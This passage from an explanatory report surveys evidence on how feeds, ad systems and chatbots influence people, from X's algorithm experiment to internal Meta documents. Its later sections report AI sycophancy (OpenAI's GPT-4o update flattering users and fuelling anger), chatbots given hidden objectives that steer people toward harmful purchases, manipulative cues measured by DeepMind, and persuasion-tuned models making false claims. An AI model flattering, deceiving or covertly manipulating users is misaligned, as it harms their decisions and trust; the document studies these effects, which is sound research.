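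*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the platform's own algorithm. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited American users of both, randomly assigned them to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Most earlier experiments had only switched an algorithm off, whereas this one also switched it on for people who had been using the chronological feed.

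| Share of users who… | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

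Switching the algorithm on significantly changed all four figures, while switching it off changed none. The people who switched it on ended up much like those who had used it all along, as one would expect if the algorithm shifts people once and the shift lasts.

The likely reason is in the last row. X's algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many by news organisations. Some users began to follow the activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds. The researchers calculated that seven weeks with the algorithm would leave a person's chronological feed with 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts. Part of the feedback loop therefore depends on the list of accounts a user follows, which stays the same when the algorithm is turned off.

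Another possible explanation is that people had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who did so may react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues allowed for differences such as age and education, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality.

Overall, switching on the algorithm moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with the algorithm would be more conservative about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Democrats' views hardly changed.

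The experiment doesn't show that anyone at X chose this result. Elon Musk owned the company during the experiment, but an earlier study had found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, long before he bought it, also favoured right-wing posts. Optimising for a measure such as engagement could produce a political tilt that nobody intended if conservative activists' posts happened to get more replies.

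These studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. When researchers switched off the algorithm on Facebook, Instagram and X, users' attitudes did not change on any of the three. The results do conflict on hostility between parties, which changed in the browser extension experiment but not in the one with X's own algorithm. The extension changed only the hostile posts, whereas X's algorithm also adds entertainment and removes news, which may dilute or offset the effect.

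Experiments on YouTube's recommendations support the sceptics. In 2025 Naijia Liu and co-authors reported four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used an imitation of YouTube with real videos and either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant had little effect on people's views on policy. But the exposure was short, and participants, unlike users of X, had no chance to build up a list of subscriptions.

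### What engagement ranking picks out

Smitha Milli and co-authors tested whether people want what Twitter's algorithm chooses for them. In February 2023 they showed 806 users posts from their own algorithmic feeds and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. The algorithm chose more posts that expressed anger or attacked political opponents. Users said the political posts it chose made them feel worse about their opponents, and on the whole they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones.

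A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* provides similar evidence. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports the study's finding that X's feed favours posts that conflict with users' stated values, especially for people on the left. The researchers suggest that this may happen because people reply to posts they dislike in order to argue with them. A system that counts replies as engagement will then show them more of those posts. Nothing in the study suggests that the feed changes people's values.

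### Advertisements matched to personality

In 2017 Sandra Matz and co-authors reported three Facebook campaigns, which reached more than 3.5 million people, testing whether advertisements work better when they suit the reader's character. In one, they used Facebook likes to find women who were probably extraverted or introverted, and showed them cosmetics advertisements written for one type or the other. Women who saw a matching advertisement were about one and a half times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one.

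The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. Matching may have made purchases slightly more common, but they were still very rare.

Even that may overstate the effect. In a published reply, Dean Eckles and two co-authors pointed out that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. The researchers chose an audience for each advertisement, but Facebook's software then selected who in that audience saw it, favouring people it predicted would respond. The extraverts who saw the "extravert" advertisement may therefore have been more likely to buy anyway than the extraverts who saw the other one. As in the example of Anna and her coffee, the system would then get credit for purchases it had only predicted. Some of the measured effect may be real persuasion, but nobody can tell how much.

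### Political advertising and microtargeting

Political microtargeting means using data about voters to choose which advertisements each of them sees. In a 2023 study, Ben Tappin and co-authors used machine learning to match policy messages to the people most likely to find them persuasive. In survey experiments, the matched messages moved opinion by 70 per cent more, on average, than the alternatives, though this advantage appeared mostly on one of the two issues tested. Matching on more than one fact about a person did not increase the advantage. Participants read the messages in a survey, where they could not scroll past them.

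To test the advertising that campaigns actually ran, Allcott and colleagues studied 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram as part of the 2020 project. They removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. For another group on Facebook, they removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of named people. These advertisements made up 62 per cent of the total.

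They found no detectable effect of either removal on knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or how people felt about Trump. For most attitudes, they could rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations. One reason is that the campaigns were mostly not trying to change minds. Most presidential advertisements went to a party's own supporters, 46 per cent asked for money, and 26 per cent aimed to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds.

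The results on votes are less certain. Each party mostly advertised to its own side, so the effects could cancel out in an overall average. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect on each party's supporters, counting a vote for their candidate as +1 and a vote for the opponent as −1. They estimated that seeing the advertisements added about 20 net votes per 1,000 supporters, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 fewer to 42 more. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with an effect large enough to win a close election for a candidate whose opponent did not advertise.

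The advertisements may still have been worth the money to the campaigns. They cost about $1.39 per supporter, and Allcott and colleagues can't rule out that they raised more than that in donations alone. The researchers conclude that the effect on the election was minimal at best, which is fair for a contest where both sides advertised heavily.

### An advertisement writer that learns from clicks

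People wrote the advertisements in these tests, but Meta has since trained a language model to write them, using human behaviour as the training signal. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* how they built the model, AdLlama, for a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text.

The researchers started with records of advertisers who had tried several texts with the same picture and the same audience. They compared these texts in pairs and counted the one that a larger share of viewers had clicked on as better. They used the pairs to train a second model to score any text by its likely appeal. AdLlama then wrote texts, the second model scored them, and the researchers adjusted AdLlama's weights to favour texts that scored well. They subtracted points for length, because AdLlama's texts tended to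 be too long, and for straying too far from its original style.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an older model that had learned to imitate good advertisements. About 3.3 per cent of viewings led to a click in the AdLlama group, compared with about 3.1 per cent in the other group. That is a relative gain of 6.7 per cent, though the margin of error ranges from less than 1 per cent to about 13 per cent.

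Jiang and his co-authors, all current or former Meta employees, attribute the gain to the training, but some of it may come from the number of versions advertisers used. Those with AdLlama used an average of 19.9 versions of their texts, compared with 16.8 for those without it, and Meta's delivery system favours whichever version performs best. Having more versions to choose from could raise clicks even if the average text were no better.

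AdLlama is the clearest case so far of the process that worried Chollet, because Meta rewarded software for getting clicks, and people on a live service then clicked more. But Jiang and colleagues trained it in a single round on old data, so it didn't learn from the clicks on its own texts. An advertiser also had to approve each text. A click is a modest result, which the researchers used because purchases are too rare to learn from easily. They don't report whether anyone bought more.

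### Prompts to take a walk

Health apps use similar methods with the user's agreement and towards a goal the user shares. HeartSteps, for example, suggests short walks. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes its first trial, in which 37 adults wore activity trackers for 42 days. Up to five times a day, the app randomised whether to send a suggestion, and it tailored each one to the person's situation. It sent none if the person was already walking.

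This design tests the same person repeatedly, with and without the prompt, so it comes close to the test that strong programming would have to pass. Predrag Klasnja and co-authors published the main results in 2019. On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the usual 253 over the next half hour, an increase just short of statistical significance. The effect was 167 steps at the start of the trial but faded over the weeks, presumably because people got used to the prompts or tired of them. Ten of the 37 participants never interacted with the app, and the later analysis left them out.

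The first version of HeartSteps didn't learn, but Peng Liao and co-authors designed a later one that uses reinforcement learning to adjust the chance of sending a prompt based on how each person responds. It also tracks how many prompts the person has had recently, because a prompt that works now may make the next one easier to ignore. Planning ahead therefore favours sending fewer prompts, whereas in the simulated feeds it favoured changing people's tastes.

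A longer trial should show more about fading. In *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, Spruijt-Metz and colleagues describe a plan for participants to wear a tracker for a year while the app keeps randomising its suggestions. Keeping people involved for that long is difficult. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses data from only ten of the participants, chosen partly because less than 40 per cent of their data was missing.

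Machine learning may be more useful for setting goals than for sending prompts. Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, compared software-adjusted personal step goals with a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day. After ten weeks, both groups of the 64 participants were walking less than at the start, but the decline was about 960 steps a day smaller in the group with personal goals. Even when people want to be steered and wear a device that measures the result, the software may only slow their return to old habits.

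### How a small effect can decide an election

Facebook's voting reminder raised turnout by about 0.4 of a percentage point. Suppose that a social network showed such a reminder only to the two million supporters of one candidate in a state, and that it worked equally well there:

extra votes = people reached × change in the chance of voting = 2,000,000 × 0.004 = 8,000

A voting reminder like Facebook's, shown only to the losing candidate's supporters, would have reversed George W. Bush's 537-vote win in Florida in 2000, which gave him the presidency. It would not have reversed Joe Biden's win in Georgia in 2020, by nearly 12,000 votes. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain warned in 2014 that a platform could use reminders selectively in this way, which he called "digital gerrymandering". No evidence suggests that Facebook ever did so.

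Only about four in every 1,000 supporters would act differently. The network could predict the total quite well, but it could not identify which supporters would change or control any particular person.

AdLlama's effect is likewise small per viewing but large in total. It raises clicks from 31 to 33 per 1,000 viewings, which adds two million clicks over a billion viewings. Advertisers will pay for those clicks even if each viewer remains very unlikely to click.

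Small effects can also add up for one person if the same choice recurs often enough. A person who watches one more clip before bed on 40 per cent of nights does so 146 times a year. If autoplay raises the chance to 42 per cent, and the effect doesn't fade, the total is 153, only seven more. HeartSteps gives some reason to doubt that the effect would last all year, but a prompt is easier to ignore than a clip that has already started.

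## What records of deployed systems show

Meta's engineers published the objective they used to train AdLlama. For most feeds, outsiders have to piece the objective together from engineering papers, released code, leaked documents and court exhibits. Other records, such as years of posts on Instagram and Twitter, show what people did while these systems were running.

### The objectives of feeds and advertising systems

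In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by watch time instead of views, because ranking by views had rewarded misleading titles. Paul Covington and two colleagues at Google described a later version in 2016, which predicted how long a viewer would watch each video. By 2019, according to a paper by Zhe Zhao and other Google engineers, the system also predicted likes and dismissals, and engineers set the weight of each prediction by hand.

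YouTube also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president at the company, said in 2021 that only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Few people answer the survey, so another model predicts how everyone else would have responded. A star rating is closer than a click to what a person wants on reflection, but it covers only one video at a time. A viewer can give five stars to each of ten videos and still wish she had stopped after the second.

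Facebook announced in January 2018 that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over time spent. The new objective still measured behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from leaked internal documents, that a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. A Polish political party told Facebook that the change had led it to raise the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. This is only the party's own account, but it fits Clementson's argument that ranking changes what people post. Facebook later cut the value of the angry emoji in stages, reaching zero in 2020. The Washington Post reported that people then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

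TikTok engineers explained their feed to colleagues in a document that The New York Times obtained in 2021. They wanted to raise time spent and retention, which means whether people come back. In simplified form, they scored each video like this:

score = chance of a like × value of a like + chance of a comment × value of a comment + expected playing time × value of playing time + chance of a play × value of a play

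Twitter published the actual values for its own feed in 2023, shortly before it became X.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then responds to | 75 |
| Negative feedback, such as muting the author | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

The ranking code that Twitter released gave replies much more weight than likes. If a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it, the photo scores 0.06 on those two actions alone. A provocative political post with a 2 per cent chance of each scores 0.28, so it appears first. Smitha Milli audited Twitter's feed a few weeks before the code was released. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that the extra anger in the posts the algorithm chose was 0.47 standard deviations.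 Ranking the same posts by users' survey answers reduced the anger, though it may also have reinforced echo chambers.

In January 2026 X released the code that replaced its earlier recommendation algorithm. In the new version, a model based on the chatbot Grok predicts about 15 actions, including how long people spend on a post. X did not release the weight given to each action, so outsiders know which actions count but no longer know how much.

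Advertising systems optimise behaviour more openly, since the advertiser chooses the behaviour. Meta ranks advertisements mainly by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser is paying for, such as buy a coat. A system like that sends the coffee reminder to Anna, who was going to buy anyway. In 2025 Meta began offering a setting called incremental attribution, which aims for purchases that would not have happened without the advertisement and, if it works, will send the reminder to Ben instead.

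### A changed person or a changed menu

Ordinary viewing logs lack the comparisons needed to tell whether a feed has changed someone's tastes. Suppose a viewer watched two cookery clips in January and ten in June. If the feed showed her ten cookery clips in January and 50 in June, she watched one in five both times, and the increase could simply reflect how many she was shown. Even if she went from watching one in five to two in five, the feed may have become better at picking good cookery clips. To find out whether she had changed, the company would have to show her the same mixed selection in both months. To find out whether its recommendations were the cause, it would also need to compare her with similar viewers who had a different feed.

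Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, avoided part of this problem by studying when people post, which users choose themselves. They started from the finding that rats in Skinner's boxes press a lever faster when food comes at a higher rate, because they miss more food with every pause. If likes work the same way, people should leave shorter gaps between posts when their recent posts have received many likes.

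The researchers tested this on about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18 per cent (roughly eight hours) shorter when the estimated reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8 to 18 per cent. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, a model in which people learn from likes explained the timing of posts better than a model with a constant posting rate.

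These records can't prove that the likes were the cause. Someone who takes up photography might post better pictures, get more likes and post more often, all because of the new hobby. Lindström and colleagues therefore added an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received a random number of likes, between 0 and 9 in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. So likes affect the pace of posting, but more than tripling their average number had only a modest effect.

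Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, found that this explanation leaves out habit. They compared seven models of when 2,696 Twitter users posted. The best ones combined learning from likes with a tendency to keep posting at the usual pace whatever the response, and they also beat Lindström's model. People who posted more often were more habitual. Half the users averaged only about one like per post, so something other than likes must have kept many of them posting. Turner and colleagues found no link between these patterns and well-being.

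Habit keeps people on a service without further reward, which suits the company. But the company cannot easily steer habitual users by adjusting the likes they receive if they take little notice of those likes.

### Likes and outrage

Likes might also change what people say. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software to recognise moral outrage and ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The others, who were less political, had tweeted about a passenger being dragged off a United Airlines plane.

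When people's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares, they expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The effect was smaller in people who had a longer history on Twitter, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers reward. It was also smaller in people whose networks were politically extreme, though these people expressed more outrage to begin with.

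Brady and his co-authors say that this part of their work, published in 2021, cannot establish causes. Outraged people may simply choose to associate with other outraged people. The other part consisted of two experiments with 120 people each, who repeatedly chose between an outraged and a neutral tweet to "post" on an imitation of Twitter. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and people chose them more and more often over 30 rounds. However, the researchers had given them an incentive to collect likes. The experiment shows that people can quickly work out what an audience rewards, but not that they would change their tone without that incentive. It also measured only what people posted, which may not reflect how angry they were.

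Ranking determines who sees a post, so if a feed promotes outrage because it gets replies, people can learn to write more of it, even if nobody at the company wants that.

### Use that people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimated how much time habit leads people to spend on these services against their own wishes. It combined usage records with a randomised experiment on about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

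Researchers paid some participants in a study $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of certain apps over three weeks. During those weeks, the paid participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group. After the payments ended, they used them 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. Simulations of feeds assume that today's exposure changes tomorrow's demand, and this is one of the few real-life measurements of such an effect. However, the study measured how much people used the apps, not which kinds of content they liked.

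Another group could set daily limits that blocked an app once they reached them. They had no financial reason to do so, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the end of the study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. Using an economic model, Allcott and colleagues then estimated that if people had no trouble with self-control, their use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent, in the long run, because each day's restraint would also weaken the habit.

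That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and it is an average across people who differ widely. In *Digital addiction* (2026), the same researchers report that weak self-control added less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They collected the data in 2020, before short videos took over many feeds. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the unwanted time is due to the design of the apps, since people also consume more than they planned of products that don't adapt to them, such as crisps.

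The participants partly understood their habit. They predicted quite accurately that cutting down for three weeks would make them use the apps less afterwards. But those who knew a bonus was coming hardly cut down in advance, although doing so would have made the bonus easier to earn.

### Drivers who try to log off

Ride-hailing companies generally treat their drivers as independent contractors, so they can't order anyone to work on a Friday night. In April 2017, Noam Scheiber described in The New York Times how the companies steered drivers instead.

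When one Uber driver tried to stop work on New Year's morning, the app told him he was $10 short of an arbitrary earnings target of $330 and asked if he was sure. It offered buttons to go offline or keep driving, with the second already highlighted. Uber's app also offered drivers their next passenger before they had dropped off the current one, much as a video service starts the next episode. Some local managers texted drivers under women's names because the drivers, most of whom were men, seemed to respond better to those texts.

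Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, tested two messages on drivers who worked at quiet times. One told them how much more they could earn by switching to a busy period, and the other how much they were losing by not switching. The second worked better, but Lyft decided not to use it. In response to the article, Uber said that drivers can stop whenever they like by tapping a button.

The driver could see the target in the message but not why the app had picked that number. The message seems to rely on a habit that Colin Camerer and other economists reported in 1997 among New York taxi drivers, who worked towards a daily income and then went home. Henry Farber looked at far more taxi trips in 2015 and found little sign of this habit, so the prompt may work on fewer drivers than its designers hoped. Scheiber's article gives no figure for the extra hours the prompt produced, and it doesn't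 describe a system that learned each driver's weaknesses. People came up with most of these tactics, tried them out and kept the ones that worked.

### The chatbot that users liked too much

OpenAI has given the most detailed account of any company of a training objective that went wrong. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains ChatGPT by rating its responses with a mix of reward signals, including whether they are correct, safe and popular with users.

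The GPT-4o update of April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

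Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users, who liked it. The results of its standard tests were also good, but none of those tests measured flattery. A few expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI overruled them because of the good results. It released the update on 24 and 25 April to a product that, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using each week. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

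The GPT-4o case confirms that training on approval can go wrong in a real product, as it did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. It also doesn't show how the chatbot changed its users, since OpenAI published no figures on how many people quit a job or fell out with a relative on its advice.

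People give a thumbs-up rating within seconds, and OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In August 2025 it wrote that it does not judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks, though it does look at whether people come back each day, week or month. It repeated the promise about time spent in January 2026, when it announced advertisements in ChatGPT. Outsiders can't check these claims, and flattery could also lead more people to come back every day.

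### A founder's testimony

Liesl Yearsley ran Cognea, a company whose software let developers build conversational assistants, from 2007 until IBM bought it in 2014. In a 2017 MIT Technology Review article, *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, she claimed that "every behavioral change we at Cognea wanted, we got." She recalled that the company could double sales or get people who had been talking to an assistant for a few seconds to talk for an hour or more a day.

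She also reported that people talked longer to the assistants than to human staff doing the same job, and volunteered their hopes, details of their love lives and even passwords. This worried her enough that Cognea built rules into its systems to keep their influence positive.

Yearsley had seen many of these conversations and had nothing obvious to gain by alarming people. But she gives no data. Doubling sales could mean going from one customer in 8,000 to two in 8,000. The people who talked for an hour a day may have been a few lonely people, or they may have been using a companion while others used a banking assistant. Without a similar group of customers who didn't get the assistant, nobody can say how much difference it made. Founders also tend to remember the projects that worked, and Yearsley was still building assistants that could form relationships with people when she wrote the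 article.

Taken literally, her claim describes programming in the strong sense, and no controlled experiment has shown anything close to that. Her observation that people confide in software is much easier to believe because it does not require a comparison.

### What companies wrote to themselves

Lawsuits over whether social media harms young people have forced companies to hand over internal documents. *'We're basically pushers'* (Katzenberger) describes one filing of 5,807 pages. OPB's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026) reported from court that a 2016 email called "teen time spent" the overall company goal for Instagram. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* reported later "milestones" for daily use of Instagram, which rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Fortune (2026)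 reported that when a lawyer asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about telling Congress that Instagram staff had no such goals, he replied that the company used to have them.

A company's business target can differ from its system's training objective. For example, engineers can train a feed to predict comments while their managers measure the minutes users spend on it. But if the managers keep whichever version increases those minutes, their choice can bring out a hidden incentive, as in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues.

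The documents also include a 2018 study by Meta staff of how long people keep using the company's products. Staff called the report "The Young Ones are the Best Ones" because those who started young stayed longest. Early exposure may create a lasting habit, but children who join at 11 may also be the ones with the most friends online, and they might have stayed just as long if they had joined at 14.

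Other researchers at the company wrote in 2019 that teenagers "can't switch off from Instagram even if they want to", and TikTok staff wrote in 2021 that compulsive use was "rampant". The Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech’s “Top Priority”* (2026) lists both quotations. They show that employees took the problem seriously when their companies could have acted on it. Zuckerberg still denies that Facebook and Instagram are addictive, as Lee (2026) reports in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*.

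The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, chose the quotations. Its list includes a Facebook document that links use of the service to lower well-being, although according to the document the effect reverses when researchers follow people over time. At the 2026 trial in Oakland, the states cited the one in five teenagers in a survey who felt worse after using Meta's apps, and Meta cited the 41 per cent in the same survey who felt better, according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. Meta was selective too, and the judge ruled that it had improperly blacked out parts of an internal chat from 2023, MLex (2026) reported. Meta has since settled with 29 states, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* records.

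Some of the most useful exhibits show what companies did not measure. YouTube staff concluded in 2018 that autoplay might be disrupting people's sleep, and that switching it off at night could help. In 2021, someone commenting on another set of slides asked how YouTube was measuring well-being and answered, "we're not?" YouTube could have switched autoplay off at night for a random group of viewers and asked them how they slept. None of the exhibits on The Tech Oversight Project's list describes such a test.

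## Experiments in which chatbots try to change opinions and decisions

To find out whether chatbots can change people's minds, researchers have mostly paid people to have a single conversation on a topic the researchers picked.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with a statement about one of 707 political issues. They then talked for about nine minutes to one of 19 language models, which argued for one side, and rated the statement again. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people an average of 11.8 points towards its side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

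Conversation was about three points more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained chatbots to persuade, which is close to what Chollet feared. They used 56,283 earlier conversations, with records of how each person's opinion had changed, to train a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the second model predicted would be most persuasive. Like the adversary in the button task, this system did all its learning before the new conversations began.

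The method added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. It added only 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

Giving a model information about the person, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, increased its persuasive effect by only 0.4 points on average. A chatbot may not gain much from this information because it can already respond to what someone says, whereas Chollet had expected software to write a different article for each reader.

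Packing the conversation with facts made the models more persuasive. Models told to present evidence moved people's opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to appeal to the person's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. When told to present evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per nine-minute conversation. Only 62 per cent of them were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

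The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. Even so, this case doesn't fit neatly within the narrow definition of persuasion as openly offering reasons that a person can weigh, because the chatbot offered a new reason every 20 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to weigh them.

People's opinions of well-known politicians may be harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes.

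### Getting people to sign

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions, which takes more effort than changing an answer on an opinion scale. People in the UK talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes about one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In the first experiment, people who had discussed a petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had talked to a chatbot about something neutral. In the second, which tried new strategies, the difference was 19.7 points.

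These effects are much larger than the 0.4 percentage points that Facebook's reminder added to turnout. But signing a petition is easier than voting, and the participants had agreed to spend seven minutes with the chatbot, while Facebook users only saw a reminder as they scrolled. The increase was also concentrated among people who already supported the petition, so the chatbot mostly steered people to act on a view they held, without shifting their preferences.

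The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how much it increased signing. They compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a real correlation. But presenting evidence was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures. A company may be able to get people to do something without changing their opinions.

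### Advice from a chatbot with a hidden objective

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could talk people into choices that were bad for them. The 233 participants considered hypothetical problems about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

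One version of the chatbot tried to help. Another had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had these instructions and a list of psychological tactics. The prompt included a promise of 100 points for success, but nobody used these points to train the model.

| Version of the chatbot | Cases in which people moved to a harmful purchase | Cases in which people moved to a harmful way of coping |
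|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden objective and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8 per cent for the neutral version and 62.3 per cent for the hidden objective. These figures would reduce the gap from 33 points to about 27, which is still large.

These percentages probably overstate what would happen in a shop. People were spending an imaginary customer's money, and the products had no brand names, so anyone who became suspicious couldn't look them up. The chatbot was their only adviser, much as the experimenters in the button task controlled all the feedback.

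Some people mentioned signs that the chatbot had a hidden motive, though Sabour and colleagues did not ask about this. Among those choosing purchases, 13.2 per cent of people with the simpler manipulative chatbot did so, compared with 28.9 per cent of those whose chatbot had the list of tactics. In the emotional problems, fewer than 10 per cent did. Others may have been suspicious without mentioning it. The tactics made the chatbot almost no better at influencing people's choices, and in purchases they seem to have made its manipulation easier to notice.

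### Manipulative cues and changed minds

Researchers at Google DeepMind measured how often the company's Gemini 3 Pro model used manipulative cues and how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call the first measure propensity and the second efficacy. They looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

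Researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investments and food supplements. One version of the chatbot had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards instead of talking to a chatbot. Afterwards, participants could back their choice with their own bonus, for instance by putting it into the investment strategy they had chosen.

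In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies contained a manipulative cue when the chatbot had instructions to use them, and 8.8 per cent when it didn't. Yet both versions changed people's views on policy about equally often. The instructions strengthened more people's existing leanings about investments and got more people to switch supplements, but they made little or no difference on most measures.

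Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's minds. They may have put people off, or the chatbot may have resorted to them when someone was already resisting. By contrast, when Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the user in *CogManip*, more manipulation was associated with much less resistance. GPT-4o's behaviour may just fit the theory of manipulation better than real people's does.

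DeepMind's results don't show how many people the chatbot manipulated. The efficacy measure also counts people who changed their minds because of a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it *persuasive* efficacy. The control group's cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows how much more effect a chatbot has than one-sided reading, and would miss any effect the two share. The chatbots' advantage over the cards was clearest in finance and weakest in health, where the cards worked unusually well.

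### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot with no hidden goal can still distort a decision just by agreeing with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong. On average, the models told them they weren't at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

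In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. After eight rounds, those with the flattering chatbot felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. That fits what happened with OpenAI's flattering update of GPT-4o.

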